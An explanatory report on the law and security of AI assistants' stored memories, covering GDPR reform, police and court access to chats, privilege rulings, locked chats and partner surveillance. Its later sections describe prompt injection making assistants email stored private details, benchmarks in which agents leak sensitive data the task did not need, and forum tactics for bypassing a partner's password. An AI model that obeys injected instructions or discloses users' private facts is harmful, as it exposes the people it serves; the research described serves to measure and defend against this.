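EU data protection law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's draft would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't itself identify the person. That would have made little difference to OpenAI or Google, which know whose account a memory belongs to, but it could have mattered for specialist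 companies that store memories for other developers under a code instead of a name.

The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the present definition, add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and make it easier to train AI. The privacy group noyb strongly objects in *AI* (2026), calling the result "digital expropriation" and arguing that it creates massive loopholes for AI companies. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, the existing rules apply.

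There is also little enforcement to learn from. As of early December, no European authority appears to have announced a decision in 2026 about an assistant's memory feature. The closest example is Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the company behind Replika. The fine concerned the company's legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice and its failure to check users' ages, not whether Replika forgot what people asked it to forget. Many of the answers above are therefore based on the wording of the GDPR and on cases about exam papers and church volunteers, and a court could disagree with some of them.

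### If the memory disappears

Nearly all these rules limit what a company may keep. But a user who relies on an assistant may find that the record of their medication is gone and that they no longer remember it themselves.

The GDPR helps users if the loss was an accident. Article 5 requires protection against accidental loss, destruction and damage. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to keep data available and restore access promptly after an incident. A breach of security that destroys or alters personal data counts as a personal data breach even if nobody has stolen anything. The company normally has to report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to users is high, the company must tell them too. A server failure that erases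 a million medication records could pose a high risk, and users who were harmed might claim compensation if the company's security had been inadequate.

Data protection law helps users much less when the software works as the provider intended. Suppose the system rewrites its summary of a user and drops their penicillin allergy to make room for a new hobby. No one has breached security. The user could argue that the record is no longer "adequate" for its purpose and ask the provider to complete it, but only if they notice the gap and remember what belongs there. A copy of their data requested after the rewrite may include the old chat in which they mentioned the allergy. It won't if they have deleted that chat.

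Article 18 of the GDPR gives people a limited right to have their data kept. A person can require a company to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs the data for a legal claim. They can also do this if the company processed the data unlawfully and they would rather have its use restricted than have it erased. Neither case covers someone who only needs the data to remember something, such as which tablets they stopped taking.

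A provider can also decide to keep memories for less time. It has to tell users how long it stores their data, or how it decides, so a change shouldn't come as a complete surprise. But cutting the life of every memory from ten years to one would make it easier for the provider to comply with the GDPR's limit on how long personal data can be stored. The GDPR gives users a right to a copy of their data while the record exists, and a narrower right to move some of it elsewhere, but no general right to make the provider keep it.

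## What should happen when police or courts want the memory?

The GDPR mostly limits what a provider may keep. Police, prosecutors and people suing each other can force a provider to hand over what it has kept, and a court can force it to keep what a user has tried to delete. American rules matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are American companies. A user in Madrid is in a somewhat different position. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, an Irish company holds the data of users in the European Economic Area, and police there normally need an order under Irish law.

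### How others can obtain a memory

If an assistant has stored that a user met a former business partner on 12 May, other people could get that information in several ways.

| Route | What US law generally demands | When the user usually finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Police search the user's phone | A warrant, unless the user consents | At the time |
| Police demand chats or memories from the provider | A warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause | Before disclosure, unless the law forbids telling them |
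| Police demand account details, such as a name or payment record | A subpoena, which often needs no judge | Before disclosure, unless the law forbids telling them |
| Police ask the provider for help in an emergency | No court order. The provider may disclose data if it believes someone could die or suffer serious injury | Sometimes only afterwards |
| An opponent in a lawsuit asks for it | Relevance to the case, within limits the court sets | When the request arrives |
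| The provider contacts the authorities itself | Providers must report child sexual abuse material they find, and may report some threats to life | Often when police act |

In their Washington Post review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot conversations. The real number is probably higher, since police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain.

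In many of these cases the conversations came from the user's own device. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even when they have arrested its owner. But the owner can agree to a search, and a defence lawyer told the Post that most people do. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri suspected of damaging 17 cars, let officers look through his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

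If police go to the provider instead, the relevant statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and remote computing in mind. It sets different requirements for account details and for the contents of communications. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that a user's prompts and the model's replies both count as contents. Federal investigators appear to agree, because they obtained warrants before getting such data from OpenAI and xAI.

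A derived memory should count as contents too. The act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which fairly describes a summary of someone's chats. But it is uncertain whether a court would apply the act to chatbots at all. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of privacy lawyers who thought it should apply but admitted that a judge might disagree because of the act's outdated definitions. The act also has no rule excluding evidence that police obtained by violating it. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, point out that parts of the act still let the government get user content without a warrant, and propose a single warrant rule for all such content.

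For now, company policy fills some of the gap. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police any content. xAI, which makes Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process" and lists a subpoena as one example, so users can't tell from its policy whether police would need a warrant.

In a civil case, the other side normally asks the user for the records. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one from when he was 14, in which he asked what a remark by his father meant. The companies had a legitimate reason to look for evidence about his mental health, since the lawsuit was about it, but that was no reason to make his question about his father public. A judge can let both sides' lawyers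 read such material while keeping it sealed, and that should be the default for a child's private conversations.

An opponent in a lawsuit can also seek the data from the provider, but the Stored Communications Act makes this difficult. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of communications, with exceptions for law enforcement but none for civil subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) also tells civil lawyers that it may object if they haven't first tried to get the data from the other party.

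### How often police ask

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives. The latest figures are on its *Trust & transparency* page, and earlier ones are in its reports for 2024 and 2025.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (account details) | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

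In the second half of 2025, the last six months covered, content requests nearly doubled, and non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled. OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Police were therefore much more likely to get data with a warrant than by only claiming an emergency.

The risk to any one user is still tiny. The 62 successful content requests covered 84 accounts, and Pfefferkorn notes that more than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's products each week, so the requests reached roughly one account in ten million over six months.

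Anthropic's most recent report covers July to December 2025, when the company received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven. It received no emergency requests. In the first half of 2025, it had received no requests of these kinds. Anthropic and OpenAI can disclose national security demands only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 is 0 to 249, so it may have received none.

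These figures leave out phone searches and civil cases, and they don't show whether the content included stored memories. They also count only what governments asked for. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079, most of them because an upload matched a known abuse image. The companies therefore volunteer far more than governments demand, though nearly all of it concerns child sexual abuse. OpenAI wouldn't tell the Post how many users it has reported to police over other dangers. It should publish that number alongside the others, because users have as much interest in knowing about these reports as about government requests.

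### A recollection, a diary and a provider's records

American law protects a fact differently depending on where a person keeps it. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case. If the user keeps the 12 May meeting with the business partner only in their own memory, police can't make them disclose it when doing so could incriminate them.

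A paper diary gets less protection. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Police with a warrant can take the diary and read it, and the Fifth Amendment generally doesn't protect what someone chose to write down. But officers usually have to come to the house to get it, so the owner knows about the search.

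A provider's records used to get the least protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records, because the customer had given the information to someone else. Under a strict reading of this rule, called the third-party doctrine, the Constitution wouldn't require police to get a warrant for anything a user had told an assistant.

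So when a person stops remembering a date because the assistant has it, the date moves from their own memory, where the law protects it best, to a record whose protection is uncertain. The law makes no exception for people who had no choice. It would treat Otto's notebook, from the philosophers' example, as his papers rather than his memory, even though he has no other way to remember.

The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in 2018 and again on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google supplied the data from its Location History feature. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that six of the nine justices considered obtaining this data a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice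 Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the location records to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars" that users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court reached this conclusion even though users had to switch the feature on.

An assistant's list of someone's appointments is very much like a calendar, so this reasoning should protect it, but no case has yet settled the point. The holding concerned location data. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to search histories and Amazon purchases, which suggests that a later court might try to exclude records like those.

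Derived memories are the hardest case because a user can't easily claim to regard "User seems lonely" as their own if they have never seen it. But it would be perverse to let police get the software's guess more easily than the messages it came from. The Court protected the location records in *Chatrie* even though Google's software had compiled them.

### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Police with a valid warrant can generally use what they find unless a privilege applies. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He already had lawyers, but he used Claude, without their asking him to, to write reports on how he might defend himself. The FBI searched his home when it arrested him that November and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had entered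 information from his lawyers, had made the documents to talk to them, and had later shared the documents with them.

In February, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the privilege claim in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026). Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that Claude isn't a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. He added that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations, trained on them and might disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't directed him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff thought, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant helping with a case can.

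A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't apply either, because it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't requested the documents or put their strategy into them. In May a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

A footnote in the ruling may matter more than the main decision for people who use an assistant as their memory. In it, Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged because it came from his lawyers, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Someone who tends to forget what their lawyer tells them can normally write it in a notebook and keep it confidential, but under Rakoff's reasoning they could lose the privilege by asking ChatGPT to remember it.

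Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the result, because Heppner would have had no privilege either if he had typed his questions into Google or talked his case over with a well-informed friend. But they think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude wasn't a lawyer. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Claude's, and lawyers can store privileged documents on such services without losing the privilege if they take reasonable care. In 2024, a federal appeals court also held that Google's terms of service didn't end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails.

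They also object that the reasoning favours people with money. A client who pays a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour to help them talk to their lawyer keeps the privilege, while one who uses an AI translator might not. Their criticism is convincing. They acknowledge that training on conversations may distinguish a chatbot from an ordinary storage service, but that would be a reason to check whether the company trained on this user's chats, not to treat everyone who accepted a privacy policy as having made their chats public.

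### Warner v. Gilbarco and what followed

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case. Sohyon Warner, representing herself in an employment discrimination suit, had used ChatGPT to help draft her filings. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she replied that they "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process".

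Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* explains that people lose work-product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. Patti held that using ChatGPT did neither. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons" and warned that if uploading a draft gave up the protection, hardly anyone who writes with modern software would have any.

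The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection survives unless an adversary is likely to see the material. Warner was also doing the work a lawyer would have done, whereas Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The judges disagreed mainly over whether typing something into an assistant counts as telling someone. Rakoff thought it did, and Patti thought it was more like using a word processor.

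Civil courts have mostly sided with Patti. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions in Colorado, Texas and New York that protected material people had prepared with AI. The Texas decision extended this protection to a party who had a lawyer. In the New York case, *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and uploads of a defendant who was representing himself, and Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled the subpoena. But the protection isn't automatic. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists an October decision in which a federal court in Florida refused blanket protection for a defendant's AI conversations. He would have to show, document by document, that he had prepared them for the litigation.

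These rulings do little to protect ordinary memories, because a list of tablets, a note about a friend's birthday or a record of how someone felt after a divorce isn't preparation for a lawsuit. If such a memory becomes relevant to a case, the user has to ask the judge to limit the request.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can also affect the memories of people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order affected more than 400 million people. If someone deleted a conversation about their epilepsy that June, it would have disappeared from the app, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

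OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but it had to keep much of what it had already preserved. The dispute then moved to the conversation logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that there are tens of billions of them. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the judge found the magistrate had not ignored privacy or less burdensome options.

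Removing names from 20 million conversations protects most users from a lawyer searching for copied news articles, but a reader could still recognise some people from details in their chats.

The sample was at most about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's logs, which makes the original order look far too broad. The plaintiffs had a reason to want deleted chats in particular, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might have deleted the evidence. But the court could have ordered OpenAI to preserve a random sample of deleted chats and let it erase the rest. When a court order suspends deletion, the provider should tell users on the page where they delete chats, because a notice on the company's blog won't reach them in time.

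### Victims and investigators

Some people who want these records have very good reasons. In May 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man, Darren Zhou, who according to police had spent months describing to ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Police identified the woman and found he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. OpenAI also reported a man in Brazil who had told ChatGPT he wanted a hit man to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian police arrested him.

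OpenAI banned the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not report the user, who later allegedly carried out a mass killing there. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. Families of people killed there and at Florida State University are suing the company. In the Florida case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

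OpenAI's stated test for going to the police is whether a human reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That is reasonable. A much lower threshold would send police to the homes of people who are writing crime novels or describing thoughts they would never act on. People who feared this might stop talking about such thoughts anywhere. Persistent memory makes the judgement harder, because a summary can put an angry remark from three years ago next to one from last night and make them look like a plan. A reviewer should read the original messages, with their dates, before deciding.

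Providers need to take the same care when police request data. If the software has turned a cancelled trip into "You went to Singapore in July 2026", that sentence could discredit a true alibi or support a false one. A provider that discloses a derived memory should mark it as written by the software and include the messages it was based on, if the warrant covers them.

### Should there be a privilege for AI conversations?

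Altman has argued that talking to an AI should have the same legal protection as talking to a doctor or a lawyer, since people increasingly bring it the same questions. Rakoff's opinion cites the main argument against this, from Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*, which is that existing privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer, for example, has fiduciary duties and can lose their licence, while AI providers have accepted no comparable duties.

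The company's conduct in court strengthens this objection. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought to dismiss a user's privacy claims, arguing that she had agreed to terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties. Altman was describing what the law should be, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But if legislators created a privilege, they would have to make the provider keep the same confidences. They should also let only the user invoke it, or a company could use it to hide evidence from customers suing it.

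A general privilege would still protect too much. It would have kept Schaefer's questions about the cars out of court even if police had obtained a warrant, while the same words in a paper diary would have been usable. It's hard to see why the owners of the damaged cars should lose that evidence because he typed it to an AI assistant.

A narrower rule would deal with the injustice in *Heppner*. Information that is already privileged should stay privileged when someone stores it with an assistant to remember it, as it would in a notebook. A client could then save their lawyer's advice without giving it to the other side. Together with Pell and Salgado's warrant rule, this would give users about the protection they probably assume they have now, and investigators with good evidence could still get whatever isn't privileged.

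### Storage the provider can't read

Engineers can offer protection that doesn't depend on judges. The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. Signal can't hand over the text because it doesn't have it. According to Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, ChatGPT and Claude can't work quite this way, because the company's computers have to read the question to answer it.

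Providers don't need to be able to read the memory all the time, though. A provider could encrypt each user's memories with a key that stays on the user's phone. When the user asks a question, the phone would unlock the few relevant entries and send them with the question, and the server would discard them after replying. Police who brought the provider a warrant the next day would get only scrambled text. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, already stores the chat history of its assistant Lumo so that only the user can unlock it. Some newer services go further and run the model inside sealed hardware meant to keep even the operator from seeing the conversation.

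This would cost users and other people something:

- A background process such as ChatGPT's dreaming would have to run on the user's device or in sealed hardware.
- A user who loses the key loses everything, unless they have a backup. For someone who relies on the assistant to know their medicines, that may be a greater danger than a subpoena.
- The provider couldn't search stored chats for abuse images or for threats like Zhou's, though it could still check messages as they arrive if its servers can read them.
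- Encryption does nothing when a user unlocks their phone for a police officer.

Providers should offer encrypted memory as an option, with a recovery method that the user controls and a plain warning about what happens if they lose the key. Encryption makes the most sense for memories, which build up over years, and the least for live conversations, where an immediate threat is most likely to appear. It should not be the default for everyone until recovery works well enough for people who forget things.

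### What a provider can do within the law

A provider can't promise to keep a user's secrets from a court, but it can decide in advance how much there will be to find. Companies are generally free to delete data on a regular schedule until they have to preserve it. Police can also send a preservation request, which makes a provider hold a copy for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the police apply for a warrant. If a provider deleted its inferences about a user's mood after a month, they would usually be gone before anyone asked for them.

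Google's handling of geofence warrants shows how much a company's choices matter. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police first wanted further data on all 19 devices found in the first step. They settled for nine only because Google insisted on a narrower request, and Google eventually identified three people. According to Pfefferkorn, once Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer such warrants.

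Something similar could happen with assistants. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a 2025 warrant in a child exploitation case. Investigators didn't know the suspect's name, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user from that prompt. The request was narrow, seeking one person in a serious case, but Pfefferkorn worries that a company able to find one account this way could probably list every account that had entered a given prompt.

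Memory summaries would make such searches easier, because the software has already sorted each user's details under headings. Police could ask for every user in a state whose memory mentions a certain medicine. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which would rule this out, and the company should defend that requirement in court if necessary.

Derived memories also weaken the usual limits on dates. OpenAI asks police to specify the period they want. But if a warrant covers April, a summary that the software rewrote in April may contain a diagnosis from five years earlier. The provider should disclose only the parts that came from April's messages, which it can do only if it has recorded where each part came from.

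The user needs to know about a demand in time to challenge it. The defendant in *Assini* could ask the judge to cancel the subpoena because he knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users of government requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, and OpenAI promises to do this before disclosing anything. For preservation requests, OpenAI says only that it may notify the user. When a court has forbidden notice, the provider may be the only one able to object to an excessive demand, so it has more reason to read the demand closely.

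A warning is most useful before anyone demands the user's records. When prosecutors in *Heppner* asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one. A user could read that and still think the conversation was confidential. If someone mentions an investigation, a custody dispute or a lawsuit, the assistant should tell them that a court might be able to obtain the chat and any memory created from it, and that it may be safer to ask their lawyer before going into detail.

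The assistant also has to be careful if the same person then asks it to delete everything. In one case the Post reviewed, a Michigan tyre salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge found compelling evidence that he had intentionally withheld information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees. Before deleting anything, an assistant that knows about a lawsuit should warn the user that destroying relevant records could cause more trouble than the records themselves.

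## How should the memory be protected from a partner, a thief or a planted instruction?

Police usually need a judge's approval to get someone's chats, and the user can sometimes object. Neither safeguard applies when a jealous husband picks up his wife's phone, a thief uses her password, or a stranger's web page hides instructions for her assistant. A court can punish these people afterwards, but whether they get the memory depends mostly on how the provider has built the product.

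### A partner who already has the passcode

*Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) uses the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who does harm through a device's ordinary screens and buttons, with no hacking skill. An abusive partner is the typical case. They live in the same house, may have their own fingerprint registered on the phone, and know the dates and names people use in passwords.

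For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020), Tseng, Bellini and colleagues collected more than 200,000 posts from five public forums and closely read 750 threads from the three that weren't mostly spyware advertising. People who suspected a partner of cheating asked how to check, and others told them. Some of the advice involved spyware, but much of it described ways to get around a password without spyware. Posters suggested watching the partner type the password, waiting until the partner was asleep, or looking at a family tablet that showed the same messages. Codes sent to the partner's phone as a second check gave little protection, because the phone was in the same room. Others recommended demanding the password and treating a refusal as proof of an affair.

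These forums attract people who already want to spy, so they can't show how common spying is, and the study is older than ChatGPT. But the spying methods show why a password alone fails. A password only proves that someone knows a secret, and a partner can learn it by watching or threatening the user.

An assistant also makes the search much quicker, because asking a question takes seconds and reading years of messages takes hours. When Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but kept the stored memories, general questions such as "What do you remember about me?" revealed fewer of their 83 invented details than questions about each detail did. The table shows the share each product revealed.

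| Product | General questions (%) | A question about each detail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Replika | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Copilot | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude | 6.0 | 25.3 |

A stranger who finds an unlocked phone would probably get something like the first column. A partner could get much closer to the second because they know which subjects to ask about.

### What the PIN on a locked chat protects

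OpenAI began rolling out locked chats on 20 October 2026, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026). A locked chat disappears from the regular history, pinned chats and search. The user opens it with a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, with the phone's own unlock method, such as face or fingerprint recognition.

This works well against a colleague who sees a shared screen or a child who borrows a tablet, but less well against a partner. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* says that the sidebar may still show a "Locked chats" folder, so a partner could see that locked chats exist and demand to read them. If the phone's passcode also opens the folder, a partner who knows the passcode doesn't need the PIN.

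The bigger gap is that locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT already remembered from it. Suppose a woman has spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to leave her husband, and locks those chats today. Her husband can open a new chat, ask what she has planned for March, and may get the answer from regular memory. She would have to delete the related memories as well. What she writes in the locked chats from now on is safer, because ChatGPT can use it in other locked chats but not in regular ones.

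Locking a chat also doesn't protect every copy of its contents. Tronco notes that an existing shared link to the chat still works, and that files the user had saved in ChatGPT before adding them to the chat remain visible. She also can't lock a chat that contains a scheduled task, so if she asked ChatGPT in that chat to remind her of a lawyer's appointment, she has to choose between the reminder and the lock.

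Locking a chat changes almost nothing on OpenAI's servers. The company keeps the chat as long as it would have otherwise, can train on it if the user's settings allow, and must still hand it over when the law requires. The lock doesn't add end-to-end encryption. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the organisation's conversation logs still include locked chats.

A user who forgets the PIN must reset it to continue, which permanently deletes every locked chat, along with the memories and files that only the old PIN protected. OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. The rule makes sense because otherwise an intruder could reset the PIN and read everything. But someone who relies on an assistant because they forget things may forget the PIN too, and lose their only list of medicines. And if a partner who can't read the chats is able to start a reset, they can destroy them.

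A waiting period before the reset would help in both cases, but some users need the contents gone at once, which is also the difficulty with a period for undoing a deletion. For now, a locked chat is a reasonable place for a secret the user could bear to lose, but a medication list kept there needs a second copy.

### Stolen and shared accounts

A thief is usually far away and doesn't have the user's phone, so stronger sign-in helps a lot. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional setting that turns off passwords and the codes sent by email or text. The user signs in instead with a physical security key or a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a device or in an account that syncs between devices. If a fake website tricks the user into typing their old password, the thief can't sign in with it. While the setting is on, OpenAI also emails the user about logins, ends sessions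 sooner, and doesn't train on their conversations.

In exchange, the user must keep at least two sign-in methods and a set of recovery keys. Someone who has only a recovery key left must wait 48 hours to get back in, which is a long time for a person who asks ChatGPT which tablets to take each morning. Someone who has lost all the sign-in methods and keys may never get back in.

Some of these features can backfire when the threat is a partner. A passkey on a phone generally works for anyone who can unlock the phone. Turning the setting on signs out every device, which cuts off a husband who has been reading on the family laptop but also shows him that something has changed. The login emails may go to an inbox he reads.

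For *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five experts on abuse, security and privacy about such situations. One said that deciding whether to cut off an abuser's access is much more complicated than with an ordinary intruder, because the decision has to fit the victim's safety plan. Another warned that a complete lockout could remove someone's only way of getting support. Before a user turns on such a setting, the provider should therefore list the devices it will sign out and the people it will notify.

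Couples and families who share one account also share its memory, so one person's question about dinner can bring up what another asked about a pregnancy test. Separate accounts solve most of this problem. A provider that charges for each account could encourage them by selling a household plan that gives each person their own memory.

### Memories that leave by email

An assistant that can send messages may reveal a memory even when nobody else is near the phone. This can happen because the model includes more in a message than the task needs, or because of prompt injection, in which the assistant follows instructions hidden in a text it reads, such as an email or a web page. An attacker who can plant a false memory this way may also be able to extract accurate ones.

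Jarin and colleagues tested this in Gemini, the only one of the five products they studied that would send an email without a person completing the last step. They used prompts meant to make it disclose stored details, and counted a leak when the email contained a detail that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. The leak rate was 31.9 percent, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage.

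An assistant with access to both memory and email can send intimate facts to an outsider, and Gemini's safeguards in mid-2026 didn't reliably stop this. The prompts were designed to cause leaks, so the 31.9 percent doesn't measure how often Gemini puts a private fact into an ordinary email.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on whether they share only what a task requires. Its standard is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive record from the background check.

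These 936 tasks were set in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Calendar and WhatsApp. None of the instructions included a request for the protected facts, and each task could be finished without them. The researchers ran every task five times with 12 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to tools. Six of the combinations are shown here.

| Model and software | Tasks with a leak, first run (%) | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs (%) |
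|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4 | 98.2 |

These rates are higher than users would see in daily life, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. And the facts were stored in apps, not in an assistant's memory. The comparison between agents is more informative. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked far less than most agents and still completed 97.1 percent of the tasks. The same model leaked more in OpenClaw, so the provider can't leave the problem entirely to the people who train the model.

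The five runs also suggest that the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. If each run of each task had an independent 32.5 percent chance of a leak, about 86 percent of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵) would have leaked at least once, but only 46 percent did. A provider that finds the kinds of task prone to leaks can fix a good part of the problem.

The agents were better at protecting facts that look sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1 percent of the protected credit card details and 29.4 percent of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5 percent of the booking details and 84.7 percent of the personal preferences. For a woman who is about to leave her husband, a leaked hotel booking could be more dangerous than a leaked card number.

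One defence is to keep the facts away from the model that writes the message. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an earlier design for assistants that fill in forms. A supervisor model checks each requested item, taking into account who would receive it and whom it concerns, and passes on only the items it approves. If it is unsure, it can ask the user. A planted instruction can't extract an address that the writing model never received, although the supervisor can still approve an item it should have withheld.

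OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a blunter tool that restricts how ChatGPT can connect to the web and other services. OpenAI announced it for organisations in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* and later began offering it to personal accounts, according to its help page on Lockdown Mode. The restrictions are fixed rules, so they hold even if the model follows an injected instruction. The user gives up many useful tools, so the mode suits people with a particular reason to expect an attack.

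Most people would do better with a default under which an assistant writing to someone else starts without access to memory and gets only the entries the message needs. Before sending, it should show the user any fact that came from memory rather than their request. It should ask for approval only when the message contains such a fact, because people asked to approve every email would soon do so without reading.

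### When to ask for the PIN

Users on OpenAI's forum have asked for stronger protection than locked chats. In the thread *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, they ask for a lock on the whole app that also stops anyone from asking about memories. Another proposal, *Feature Request*, would require a PIN before any answer that relies on stored memory. Jarin and colleagues also recommend a PIN or password for the most sensitive memories.

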